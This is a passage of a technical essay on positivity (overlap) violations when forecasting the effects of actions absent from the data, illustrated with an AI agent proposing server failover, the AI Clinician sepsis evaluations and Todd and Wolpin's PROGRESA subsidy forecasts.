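# Positivity violations when predicting the effects of actions absent from the data

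## What positivity requires, and what is lost without it

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of an action from records of what happened when people took it. It depends on several conditions, including positivity, also called overlap, which requires every action being compared to have had a probability above zero in every kind of situation considered. Positivity fails outright for a proposed action that nobody has taken. Epidemiologists and economists have known about this problem for decades, and it now arises whenever an AI system suggests a plan of its own.

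Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 outages of an online service. Each time, an engineer either restarted the servers or rolled the software back to its previous version. An AI agent reads the records and proposes a third remedy, failover, which means sending all traffic to a standby copy of the service in another data centre. No engineer at the firm has ever done this. The firm wants to know how often failover would get the service running again within 15 minutes, and this is what it has to go on:

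| Kind of outage | Restart | Rollback | Failover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after a new software release (400) | 40 of 100 recovered | 270 of 300 recovered | never used |
| Any other time (600) | 400 of 500 recovered | 30 of 100 recovered | never used |

### Potential outcomes and the three assumptions

The potential outcome Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if the engineer took action a, with 1 for recovery within 15 minutes and 0 for anything else. Every outage has three potential outcomes, Y(restart), Y(rollback) and Y(failover), but the log records only the one for the action taken, because nobody can replay the same outage with a different action. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Bulbulia, 2024, *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*). The way around it is to estimate an average, E[Y(a)], which is the recovery rate if every outage received action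 a.

The behaviour policy, P(a | x), is the rule or habit the engineers followed when choosing action a in a situation of kind x. They rolled back three times in four after a release and one time in six at other times. P(failover | x) is zero in both rows.

Three assumptions connect the log to the target. Consistency means that if the engineer took action a, the recorded outcome is Y(a). This fails if "restart" covers both rebooting one server and rebooting all of them. No unmeasured confounding means that, among outages of the same kind, the choice of remedy was unrelated to how the outage would have responded to each one. This fails if engineers saved rollbacks for outages that looked hopeless for reasons the log doesn't record. Positivity means that P(a | x) is above zero for every x that occurs. Some accounts, such as *Causal Effect Estimation with TMLE* (2025), also require that the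 action taken on one unit has no effect on another unit's outcome.

Im and Cho (2023), in *Active & Passive Causal Inference*, point out that these assumptions have to hold when people collect the data, not when they analyse it. This is especially clear for positivity, because if last year's log contains no failovers, no later analysis can add one.

### Two formulas, and where each one breaks

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, derive the standard adjustment formula in a way that shows exactly which assumption does which job:

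$$E[Y(a)] = \sum_x E[Y(a)\mid x]\,P(x)$$

$$= \sum_x E[Y(a)\mid A=a,\,x]\,P(x)$$

$$= \sum_x E[Y\mid A=a,\,x]\,P(x)$$

The top line splits the average by kind of outage. The middle line restricts each kind's average to outages in which the engineer took action a, which leaves its value unchanged if there's no unmeasured confounding and such outages exist. The bottom line replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one, by consistency.

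The formula gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54% for rollback and 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 80% = 64% for restart. The raw recovery rates, 75% for rollback and 73% for restart, put the two in the wrong order because engineers mostly rolled back in the outages where rolling back works.

For failover, the middle line is undefined. It contains the average outcome among outages in which an engineer used failover, but the log contains no such outages, so the average is zero divided by zero. The top line is still defined, because failover has some true recovery rate in each kind of outage. Without the middle line, however, we can't write that rate in terms of the logged data.

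The weighting formula reaches the same target by another road:

$$E[Y(a)] = E\!\left[\frac{1\{A=a\}\,Y}{P(a\mid X)}\right]$$

Here 1{A = a} is 1 for records with action a and 0 for the rest. Within each kind of outage, only a share P(a | x) of the records have action a, so dividing by that share makes them represent the whole group. Each of the 270 recoveries after a post-release rollback counts as 4/3 and each of the 30 other rollback recoveries counts as 6, for a total of 540 in 1,000, or 54% again. Proving that the two formulas always match requires multiplying and dividing by P(a | x), which for failover means dividing by zero.

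A planner, the part of a system that proposes and picks actions, will usually randomize among them. If it takes action a with probability π(a | x), each record gets the importance weight π(a | x) / P(a | x). *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives the more general form of positivity that then applies, which is that any action the plan could take in a situation must also have been possible in that situation in the data. A planner that only changes the shares of restarts and rollbacks meets this condition, but one that gives failover even a 1% share violates it.

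Causal diagrams can identify effects that simple adjustment can't, but the standard results for them also assume positivity. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) shows that ignoring this assumption leads to wrong conclusions, and that an earlier published algorithm lost its guarantee once the assumption was restored.

### Two worlds with the same log

Perhaps a better formula exists. To rule that out, we have to show that the answer isn't identified, meaning that even unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, wouldn't fix a single answer. Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, separates identification from defining the hypothetical outcomes and from estimating them with a finite sample. So suppose the firm has unlimited records.

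Two hypothetical worlds have the same mix of outages, the same engineers with the same habits, and the same recovery rates for restart and rollback. They differ in failover, which restores the service in 95% of outages of either kind in the strong world and 5% in the weak world. Consistency and no unmeasured confounding hold in both worlds, so we can't use either assumption to tell them apart.

The probability of a record showing situation x, action a and outcome y is

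$$P(x)\;P(a\mid x)\;P(Y(a)=y\mid x)$$

The first two factors are identical in the two worlds. The third differs only when a is failover, and in that case the second factor is zero. Every possible record therefore has the same probability in both worlds, and so does every possible log, however long. Any method that turns the log into a forecast must behave the same way in both. If it forecasts 95%, it is off by 90 points in the weak world. The forecast with the smallest worst-case error is 50%, which is off by 45 points in either world.

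The figures 95 and 5 are only examples, since any recovery rate from 0 to 100% would leave the same log. Without further assumptions, even a method that reports a range instead of a single number has to report the full 0 to 100%.

Testing the predictor on held-out records doesn't help either, because they come from the same engineers. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives a small example in an appendix on the need for positivity. A starting score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, treatment adds 1 to it, and nobody in the data receives treatment. A rule that predicts the starting score for the untreated and 0 for the treated fits every record perfectly, but it would be wrong about anyone who was treated, because their true score would be 1 or 2.

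### Why randomising doesn't help

The missing remedy is a separate problem from confounding, the better-known obstacle, and would remain even if the firm had chosen between restart and rollback by a coin flip in all 1,000 outages. No hidden feature of an outage could then affect the choice, so the raw recovery rates would be fair estimates for both actions. But the behaviour policy would assign probability one half to restart, one half to rollback and zero to the missing remedy. That zero would still remove the only term in which the strong and weak worlds differ.

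So the firm would learn no more about the third remedy from a perfect experiment on the other two than it did from its messy log. Bulbulia argues generally that without positivity, observations won't support valid causal inference even where there is no confounding. Heckman complains more broadly that even properly executed randomisation cannot settle all the causal questions that matter.

The usual response to confounding is to record more about each situation, but *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) notes that this may make positivity harder to satisfy. Suppose the release had converted the database to a new format in 20 of the 400 post-release outages. The conversion is worth recording, because such outages may be unusually hard to fix. But the old software can't read the new format, so no engineer rolled back in any of the 20, and the firm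 finds that it has no evidence about rollback in outages of this kind.

### Random and structural violations

Those 20 outages are a structural violation of positivity because the action could not have occurred in that situation. In a random violation, the action could have occurred but happens to be missing from the sample. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010; published in a journal in 2012) is the usual reference on what to do about either. *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Porter, 2011) is a long version of the same work, and it covers the practical difference between the two, which is that a larger sample does not fix a structural violation. Random violations are most common in small samples, but they also occur in large ones when analysts adjust for many variables at once.

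Medical data often contain no treated patients of a certain kind, either because the treatment is ruled out for them or by chance. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. Current guidelines make them ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs, so a registry will have no treated patients of this kind however long it runs. By contrast, if a registry happens to have no treated 55-year-olds, a few more years of data may include some.

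Zivich and colleagues describe a structural violation as a failure of identification, and a random violation as a failure to estimate an identified effect from the sample at hand. Waiting for more data can resolve a random violation, but they add that it doesn't work if any of the variables is continuous, like exact age, because some values will always be unobserved. The analyst then needs a statistical model to fill the gaps from neighbouring cases. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) describes what such a model does for patients unlike anyone in its data as "guessing".

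A cell can be empty either because an action was impossible for a group or because it was merely rare, and the data alone may not distinguish the two. Zivich and colleagues print a table in which one group has 15 people who took the action and nobody who went without it, and they describe two populations that could have produced it. In one, going without was impossible for that group. In the other, each person had a 1% probability of going without. They call the second sample "unlucky", but with 15 people at 1% each, the cell would be empty about 86% of the time.

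The firm is in the same position. If its engineers used failover once in every 1,000 outages on average, more than a third of logs this long would contain no failover. Only knowledge of how the firm works can show whether the probability of failover was zero or just low. Here there was no written procedure for failover and nobody on call knew it was an option, so its probability was zero and another million records from the same engineers would contain none. Failover was physically possible, but the violation is structural because of how people generated the data. Failover is therefore an unsupported action, meaning one that the process behind the data never produces in the situation at hand.

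### Rare actions leave a trace and absent ones don't

Suppose instead that engineers had a 0.2% chance of using failover in any outage, and the log contains two outages in which they used it. Each gets a weight of 500, and the estimated recovery rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%. This estimate is very unreliable, but anyone who checks the weights can see that it depends on only two outages.

Porter describes a real case in which about 1% of 401 changes of treatment in HIV patients, or roughly four, involved a particular mutation in the virus. One estimator put the mutation's effect on response to the drug lopinavir at 2.85, on a scale where 1 is a tenfold change in the amount of virus, with a standard error of 0.14. If that standard error were right, the evidence for an effect would be overwhelming. But capping the extreme weights cut the estimate to 0.86, and recomputing the uncapped estimate's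 standard error by resampling the patients gave 2.77, about twenty times the original figure. Porter concluded that the analysis offered essentially no information about the mutation's effect, not even its direction.

An analyst could at least find those warnings. If the two failovers are deleted from the firm's log, the largest weight falls from 500 to 6 and the log looks healthier than before. A failover record would in principle have an infinite weight, but the log no longer contains one. Porter describes the same effect, in which the variance of an estimate can fall while its bias grows rapidly as the number of cases goes from a few to none. "Double robust" methods combine a model of outcomes with a model of the behaviour policy so that either one can be wrong, but without positivity they depend on the outcome model alone.

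Whether a positivity violation shows up in software output can depend on a setting. Zivich and colleagues considered a random forest (a flexible machine-learning method) for their table with the empty cell. A minimum group size of 5 could produce a division by zero, while a minimum of 10 on the same data gave ordinary-looking probabilities that hid the problem.

Researchers often don't check whether positivity holds. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 never mentioned positivity and 25 never mentioned the assumption about confounding. Studies that used reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions, left out the assumptions more often than studies that used older causal methods.

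### What the standard remedies do to a new action

Petersen and colleagues review four responses to a violation. An analyst can restrict the sample, change the target intervention, adjust for fewer variables, or define the effect so that well-supported actions count for more. They acknowledge that each response replaces the original question with a somewhat different one that the data can answer. This is worth doing for the firm's rollback problem, but it doesn't help with failover, where the data can't answer even a modified question.

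Restricting the sample means dropping the kinds of situation in which the action never occurred. For rollback, the firm drops the 20 outages with a converted database and learns how well rollback works where it is possible, which is probably what it wanted to know. For failover, the firm has to drop all 1,000 outages, so it has no data left from which to estimate the effect.

A subtler option is to change the target intervention. *A practical illustration of the importance of realistic individualized treatment rules* studies vigorous exercise and mortality among the elderly. The data can't support a comparison between everyone exercising vigorously and no one doing so, because some elderly people are too ill to exercise that hard. A "realistic" rule prescribes the action only to people who had a reasonable chance of taking it, and assigns everyone else an alternative that similar people did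 take. This works because many elderly people do exercise. Failover is absent from the outage data, so a realistic rule would never prescribe it and would reduce to some plan of restarts and rollbacks.

Other substitutes are also uninformative about failover. One popular type estimates what would happen if the odds of an action rose by some factor, say doubled. It doesn't require positivity because it leaves zero probabilities at zero. But doubling zero odds of failover changes nothing, so the estimate is just the firm's existing recovery rate of 74%. Zivich and colleagues give the general rule that these alternatives are informative only if positivity holds in at least some kind of situation, and that otherwise they return the average under existing habits. Adjusting for fewer variables can't help either, because failover has probability zero even across all the firm's outages combined.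 An effect defined to favour well-supported actions gives failover no weight.

These methods can fail even for heavily studied actions when those actions are rare. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* examined what would happen if all non-attenders in New Zealand began attending services. Only 2–3% of them take up monthly attendance in a given year, and six waves of data with 62 background variables were not enough to support an answer. The data did support an answer about what would happen if everyone stopped attending. A researcher can study that question instead, but a firm deciding whether to try failover has no similar question that would help it decide.

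The remaining option is to make an assumption. Porter gives the example of a treatment that no woman in the data received. If we assume it works equally well in women and men, the men's results identify its effect in women. Porter calls such assumptions particularly dangerous and wants them used only where they have a solid foundation in background knowledge. The firm's data contain no cases of failover at all, so the firm would have to assume a link between different actions, which is a stronger assumption than a link between different people.

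### Heckman's three policy problems

Heckman sorts policy questions into three problems. P1 is evaluating interventions that people have already carried out, in the setting where they did so, such as how well restarts worked where the firm has used them. P2 is forecasting what an intervention from one environment will do in another, such as whether rollbacks will work as well in a new data centre. P3 is forecasting the effects of interventions "never historically experienced". Predicting the effects of failover is a P3 problem, as is everything else this subject covers, so the firm has moved far from ordinary causal inference.

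Whether a question is P2 or P3 depends on whose records count as data. If another firm has used failover and published the results, the question becomes P2, with the usual concern about how similar the two firms are. It stays P3 if no record anywhere includes both the action and its consequences.

Heckman calls P3 "a fundamental problem in knowledge" and adds that economic policy analysts have to solve it daily. Most studies of treatment effects measure what a treatment does without explaining why. Heckman grants that this narrowness is their great virtue, since it avoids many difficulties. But without further assumptions, their results apply only to the policy they measured. On this view, a forecast for P3 has to come from a model of what produces the effects. The firm would have to know why restarts fix some outages and rollbacks fix others, and its log of 1,000 outages records only that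 they did.

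## Why newly proposed actions are missing from the record

The firm's log contains no failovers because nobody on call knew that failover was an option. But an agent's recommendation can lack precedent even when the actions are familiar. The situation may be described in such detail that engineers took the same action in every matching case, or a plan may combine so many ordinary steps that the log has no example of the full sequence. People may also have avoided an action because they expected it to do harm.

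### Detailed descriptions of the situation

Recording more about each outage helps with confounding, but it also left the firm with a group of outages, those with a converted database, that included no rollbacks. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show how general this problem is in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They study strict overlap, which requires the probability of each of two actions to stay above the same positive floor η in every situation. Many modern estimators need such a floor because they divide by these probabilities.

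Suppose people take the two actions equally often overall, and the description of each situation has p details. To keep the formula simple, suppose also that the details are independent of one another within each group and that each has a standard deviation of 1. Strict overlap then implies

$$\text{average gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)}$$

where the gap for one detail is the difference between its mean in the situations where people took one action and its mean where they took the other. With a floor of 10%, the average gap can be at most 0.84 standard deviations for 10 details, 0.27 for 100 and 0.08 for 1,000. So with a long description, the two groups of situations have to look almost the same on average.

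Records usually won't cover every action in every situation, because people choose actions based on the situation. If the true average gap is 0.3 across 1,000 details, then in some situations one of the actions had a probability of about 1% or less. With 10,000 details, that limit falls to about 0.1%. These limits don't depend on sample size, so collecting more records won't change them.

Each detail in the description of a situation gives a little evidence about which action the engineers chose, and independent evidence adds up. If both actions had at least a 10% chance in every situation, no method could correctly guess the action from the description more than 90% of the time. So if a method guesses correctly 99% of the time, at most a tenth of the records come from situations where both actions had at least a 10% chance.

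D'Amour and colleagues note that details that mostly repeat one another don't tighten the limit in the same way. They also note that if engineers based their choice on only a handful of details, overlap in that handful is enough, but the analyst has to know that they chose this way.

This is a particular problem for a language model that reads the full transcript of an outage, because the transcript's thousands of details include the engineers' own messages about what they are going to do. Once the transcript includes "rolling back now", the probability of a restart is practically zero.

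Grouping similar situations puts more recorded cases in each group, but the recommended action can then depend on how the situations were grouped. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues sorted measurements from intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, into 100 groups and derived a treatment policy. They repeated the sorting four times from different random starting points, and the new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices.

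### Plans with many steps

A long plan can also be missing from the record even if each of its steps is common. Suppose that at each step of a 20-step plan, recorded behaviour has a 0.5 probability of matching the plan, whatever happened before. It matches the whole plan with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million. Even at 0.9 per step, only about 12% of records match the whole plan. Twenty steps is realistic. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), which replicates a system for treating sepsis, divides each patient's care into up to 20 four-hour steps.

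The importance weight of a whole course of action is the product of the weights at each step:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{P(a_t\mid x_t)}$$

If the plan prescribes exactly one action in each situation, every numerator is 0 or 1, so a record drops out completely the first time the person took a different action.

The usual measure of what remains is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

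$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the plan of always rolling back, the firm has 300 records with a weight of 4/3 and 100 with a weight of 6. The formula gives 242, so the 400 rollbacks are equivalent to about 242 equally weighted ones. Some researchers instead count the records with nonzero weight, which gives 400 here and is never less than the formula's result.

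The effective sample size does not reveal when an action is missing from the log altogether. Suppose the agent uses failover, which was never logged, half the time and otherwise leaves the choice to the engineers. Every logged outage then has a weight of 0.5, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 1,000, the highest it could be. The only sign of trouble is that the average weight is 0.5 instead of 1, because the log has no outages to represent the half of the time the agent uses failover.

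Even short plans can have too little matching data when situations are described in detail and some actions are much more common than others. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied drug treatment in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with only two decision points but 421 recorded features. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. Rhee concluded that importance weighting was unusable and switched to a method that fits a model of outcomes, describing it as the least problematic choice but not free of assumptions.

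### Actions people avoided

People try not to do things that they expect to go badly, so records contain the least data on the actions for which a warning would be most useful. Suppose 50 of the firm's outages happened while a disk was rebuilding, and a restart during a rebuild destroys data 60% of the time. The engineers know this, so they restart in only 2% of these outages. The firm should expect one restart among the 50, and there is a 55% chance that its log contains no case of destroyed data. If the engineers had been careless and restarted half the time, the log would contain about 15 cases, and a predictor that has only the log could learn more about the danger.

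Gottesman and colleagues saw a medical version of this. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Doctors treat most such patients aggressively and many of them die anyway, so the data associate aggressive treatment with death and contain no untreated patients for comparison. The algorithm concluded that something rarely or never tried might do better. (Planners are prone to this in general, because they search for whatever has the best predicted result.)

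Even partial avoidance of an action can cause problems. In Rhee's registry, 58.9% of patients received the most common treatment and 1.7% received the least common, a ratio of 35 to 1. Rhee also cites work with ratios as high as 6,400 to 1.

### Actions that didn't exist yet

Some actions are missing because nobody had invented them yet. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi et al., 2018) used a Boston hospital's records from 2001 to 2012 to develop a system that recommends sepsis treatment. In December 2017, US regulators approved synthetic angiotensin II, a new drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock. Every kind of patient had zero probability of receiving it in routine care from 2001 to 2012, so records from more hospitals in those years wouldn't have helped.

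Results also take time to arrive. If the outcome is survival at 90 days, an action first used today has no recorded outcome for three months. An agent that makes up new plans every day will therefore always have some plans whose outcomes haven't been recorded yet.

People often write about an action before anyone tries it, but they can only write down what they expect to happen. People have also tried only a tiny fraction of possible plans, because there are so many. For example, with 25 treatment options at each of 20 steps, there are about 9 × 10²⁷ possible courses of treatment.

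### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 17,083 intensive-care admissions. For each four-hour period, they assigned the patient to one of 750 states and the treatment to one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. They scored survival as 100 and death as −100. On 79,073 admissions from a separate database, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the system's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'.

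That comparison used importance weights, so it relied mostly on patients whose doctors had done what the system would have advised. The researchers avoided weights of exactly zero by evaluating a softened policy that takes the advised action 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time. Patients whose doctors departed from the advice therefore still count, but only slightly. If the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other treatments, and doctors were equally likely to give the advised treatment and the one they gave, a single departure divides the patient's weight by about 2,400.

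The best-known count of how many patients this leaves comes from Gottesman and colleagues. Their paper came out five months before the AI Clinician paper, shares three authors with it, and evaluates a different policy, so the count isn't strictly a criticism of the AI Clinician. But their policy used the same Boston database and the same numbers of states and treatments as the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had received what the policy advised at every step. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients.

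A policy of always doing what doctors most often did in each state matched only 167 patients, or 4%. So most of the loss of matching patients comes from the length of treatment, and only part from the novelty of the advice. With so few matches, some methods gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. One method ranked never treating anybody above every other policy, because the only patients who match that policy are those who needed no treatment.

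In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out that in the AI Clinician's published results, a policy of giving no drugs beat the doctors in most of the 500 models tested. They argued that the evaluation gives almost no weight to patients for whom the system would have done something significantly different from the doctor. If so, the system could score well by disagreeing with doctors about the patients most likely to die, because those deaths would hardly count against it. They also built their own version from 5,366 patients and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment.

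Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much smaller group of patients, so their results couldn't show how the original model behaved. That objection seems fair. They agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that their own policy benefits in the same way, since it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the action the system recommended more than 5% of the time. The system couldn't recommend treatments that doctors had almost never tried, because the researchers had removed them from its options.

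The reply deals well with the charge that individual recommendations had no precedent, but less well with whole courses of treatment. If only 5% of patients match the recommendation at each step, very few will match over a whole course. Even at 50% per step, only one patient in 8,192 would match for 13 steps.

The reply also describes a simulation of 2.5 million virtual patients, which predicted a death rate of 22.47% when the actual rate was 22.5%. But the virtual patients were treated according to the doctors' policy, so the simulation, like testing on held-out records, shows only that the model works for what doctors already do.

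Later researchers have mostly tried to stay near the data, as Gottesman and colleagues had recommended, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, train a language model to imitate doctors and use a separate model to choose among its suggestions. They report a higher estimated value than the doctors achieved, but warn that imitation doesn't guarantee that the records cover every treatment selected. The method also cannot propose new treatments, because it only chooses from the same 25 combinations. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, took a different approach to the AI Clinician and defined four clinical hazards as part of a safety assessment.

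Komorowski also co-wrote *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, the review in which most studies never mentioned positivity. Only 20 of its 79 studies looked for violations, and five more mentioned the assumption without checking it. Seven studies covered all three causal assumptions.

Of the 26 reinforcement learning studies that used real patients, 13 used a method called the U-curve, and nine of those used no other method. A U-curve plots mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the system advised. The AI Clinician paper includes plots of this kind. Finding the lowest mortality where the gap is zero isn't reliable evidence for the advice, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce the shape. Gottesman and colleagues found similar curves for a learned policy, a policy of random doses,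 and a policy of never treating anybody. For vasopressors, they couldn't tell the three curves apart.

### Is any action completely new?

It's reasonable to doubt that any action is without precedent. Failover, for example, is a way of fixing an outage, and the firm has tried to fix 1,000 outages. If we describe the action as "apply a remedy", engineers took it every time, so positivity holds, and the recovery rate is 74%.

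The trouble is what that 74% is an average of. Let C be a broad category of actions. If there's no unmeasured confounding, the recorded average for the category in situation x is

$$E[Y\mid A\in C,\,x]=\sum_{a\in C}P(a\mid A\in C,\,x)\;E[Y(a)\mid x]$$

Each action counts in proportion to how often people used it. Failover belongs to the category, but people never used it, so its recovery rate doesn't affect the result, which is 74% in both the strong world and the weak world.

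The broad description satisfies positivity but not consistency, because "apply a remedy" covers actions with very different outcomes. The firm can see this by comparing restarts with rollbacks, but it can't make the same comparison for failover.

Most real proposals sit somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the agent wants to raise a database's limit on simultaneous connections from 200 to 5,000, and the firm's change records look like this:

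| Description of the action | Earlier cases | Caused no trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | 400 | 380 |
| Raise the connection limit | 12 | 11 |
| Raise the connection limit above 1,000 | 0 | no data |

"Change a setting" has countless precedents and a 95% success rate, while this exact change has no precedents. The middle description has 12, but none of those changes raised the limit above 400. If each connection needs 10 megabytes of memory, 400 connections need 4 gigabytes and 5,000 need 50. A server with 32 gigabytes would run out of memory if the connections filled up. No row in the table shows this risk, so choosing a different row doesn't help.

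Published systems also make this trade-off. Pei and colleagues say their grid of 25 treatments balances precision about doses against the number of records in each cell. In the AI Clinician, the top level of vasopressor covers every dose above 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the researchers converted five different drugs to a common scale. A dose several times larger than any doctor had given would fall into a cell with plenty of records. Angiotensin II could also fall into such a cell once somebody chose a conversion rate for it.

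Studies can also define the timing of an action too coarsely. The intensive-care review criticises studies that compare patients who received a drug at some point during their stay with patients who never did. The drug could be given at many different points in a stay, so it isn't clear which treatment the estimated effect refers to.

Describing actions as finely as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because every action is then new. For example, no one has restarted these servers at 3:14 this afternoon under exactly this load. Everyone ignores some differences between the present case and past ones, often rightly. A lack of exact precedents therefore isn't a reason to reject a forecast unless the ignored differences affect the outcome.

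In a paper on apparent overlap violations, Lin Gui and Victor Veitch studied this problem for treatments that are part of a text. One of their examples is whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The analyst has to adjust for other features of the email, such as its topic. Nobody knows in advance which features matter, so adjusting for the whole text seems safest, but the text also determines whether the email is polite. Given the exact wording, one of the two treatments has probability zero, so overlap fails completely.

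One solution is to train a model to summarise each email, keeping the information that affects both politeness and the reply and dropping details that only reveal whether the email is polite. Polite and rude emails with the same summary can then be compared. This works when the violation is only apparent, because people do write both polite and rude emails about the same things.

A plan written by a language model will also have wording that nobody has used before, but this usually won't matter, because "restart the servers" and "reboot the machines" are the same action. Failover, however, affects the service differently from every action in the log, and a summary learned from restarts and rollbacks gives no evidence about whether that difference matters.

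## Forecasting an untried policy from a theory of behaviour

A theory can substitute for missing data if it explains what the new action would change. Suppose a government has never paid families to send their children to school, but has data on how families behave at different levels of income and of wages their children could earn. If a theory correctly describes how the payment would enter a family's decision, the government can look for families who already face the same decision for some other reason.

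Heckman thinks forecasts for untried policies have to rely on a theory of behaviour, and economists have sometimes been able to check such forecasts against events. For a Mexican school subsidy and a Californian railway, researchers fitted a model to data on people who had never encountered the new policy, then compared its predictions with what people did once the policy existed.

### Turning a subsidy into a wage and an income

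In 1997 Mexico introduced PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The monthly payment rose from 70 pesos for a child in third grade to 225 pesos for a boy and 255 for a girl in ninth grade (10 pesos were then worth about one US dollar). The government first ran an experiment, randomly assigning 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group.

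Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, tried to predict the programme's effect on enrolment using only data from the control villages. School was already free for everyone, so these data contain no variation in its price. The subsidy is an unsupported action in these data because every kind of family had zero probability of receiving it.

Their theory is a simple one. A child either goes to school (s = 1) or works for a wage w (s = 0), and the family has other income y. The family cares about its consumption c and about whether the child is in school. Without a subsidy, its consumption is

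$$c = y + w(1-s)$$

A subsidy of τ for attending school adds τs, which we can rewrite as τ − τ(1 − s). Collecting terms gives

$$c = y + w(1-s) + \tau s = (y+\tau) + (w-\tau)(1-s)$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the formula without a subsidy, except that income is y + τ and the child's wage is w − τ. A subsidised family should therefore behave like an unsubsidised family with τ more income and a child who could earn τ less.

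For example, a family might have an income of 660 pesos a month and a child who could earn 550, the medians in the data. With a subsidy of 200 pesos, the family has 860 pesos to spend if the child goes to school and 1,210 if the child works. An unsubsidised family with an income of 860 and a child wage of 350 has the same two options. If the two families have the same tastes, they will make the same choice.

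Let Y(τ) be 1 if the child would enrol under a subsidy of τ, and 0 otherwise. The theory then implies

$$E[Y(\tau)\mid y,\,w] = E[Y(0)\mid y+\tau,\,w-\tau]$$

The left side is the enrolment rate under a subsidy that nobody in the control villages received. The right side is an enrolment rate without the subsidy, which can be estimated from the control villages. Todd and Wolpin matched untreated families to other untreated families who differed from them by the amount the equation requires, whereas researchers usually match treated people to similar untreated people.

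The forecast did not require assuming any particular formula for how families weigh money against schooling. The same method works for other policies, such as a subsidy that adds a fixed amount to every hour's pay. A worker who receives the subsidy should work the same hours as an unsubsidised worker who has the same assets and whose wage equals the first worker's wage plus the subsidy.

### What the equation assumes about families

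The forecast requires the subsidy to affect the enrolment decision only through the family's budget. Goodwill towards the programme doesn't bias the forecast if the family would feel it whether or not the child attended school. But if the programme persuades parents that school matters more than they had thought, enrolment will rise for a reason whose effect can't be predicted from differences in wages or income.

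The matched families also need to have similar tastes on average. Todd and Wolpin measured a child's potential wage by the lowest wage paid to day labourers in the village, so a family and its match will usually live in different villages. If low-wage villages are also more remote, their children may have further to walk to a secondary school, which would make their enrolment lower than the theory predicts. Wages and incomes would then be confounded, even though the subsidy is not. Randomly assigning villages to the subsidy doesn't prevent this, because the forecast uses only the control group and nobody randomised wages.

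### How close the PROGRESA forecasts came

Todd and Wolpin made predictions for children aged 12 to 15, using 429 boys and 400 girls. The effects in this table are changes in the enrolment rate, in percentage points:

| Group | Predicted | Found in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–13 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Girls 14–15 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| All girls 12–15 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Boys 12–13 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Boys 14–15 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
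| All boys 12–15 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The forecasts for all girls and all boys are good. A government that had them in 1997 would have correctly expected a large effect on girls and a small one on boys. It couldn't have predicted this difference from the size of the subsidies alone, because they were almost the same for both.

The forecasts by age are much worse for boys. Todd and Wolpin predicted no effect on younger boys and a substantial one on older boys, but the experiment found the reverse, and the two errors largely cancel when the ages are combined. They conclude that their predictions usually come within 30% of the experimental result. That is true of three of the six rows, two of which combine the ages.

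Chance could explain some of the errors. The tables don't include standard errors, but an enrolment rate measured on about 200 children is typically uncertain by around 3 percentage points, and the experimental figures have sampling error too. So the results for boys neither refute the theory nor support it much.

The method also left Todd and Wolpin some choices. To predict enrolment at a given wage and income, they averaged over children whose wages were within 200 pesos and whose family incomes were within 400, giving the closest ones the most weight. The lowest wage in the data was 330 pesos, so a prediction for a child wage of 350 relied mainly on children with higher wages. This would tend to make the predicted effect too small if lower wages raise enrolment. Other researchers had already published results from the experiment by 2006, so the calculation was a forecast only in that it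 left out the treated villages.

### Where the wage and income data run out

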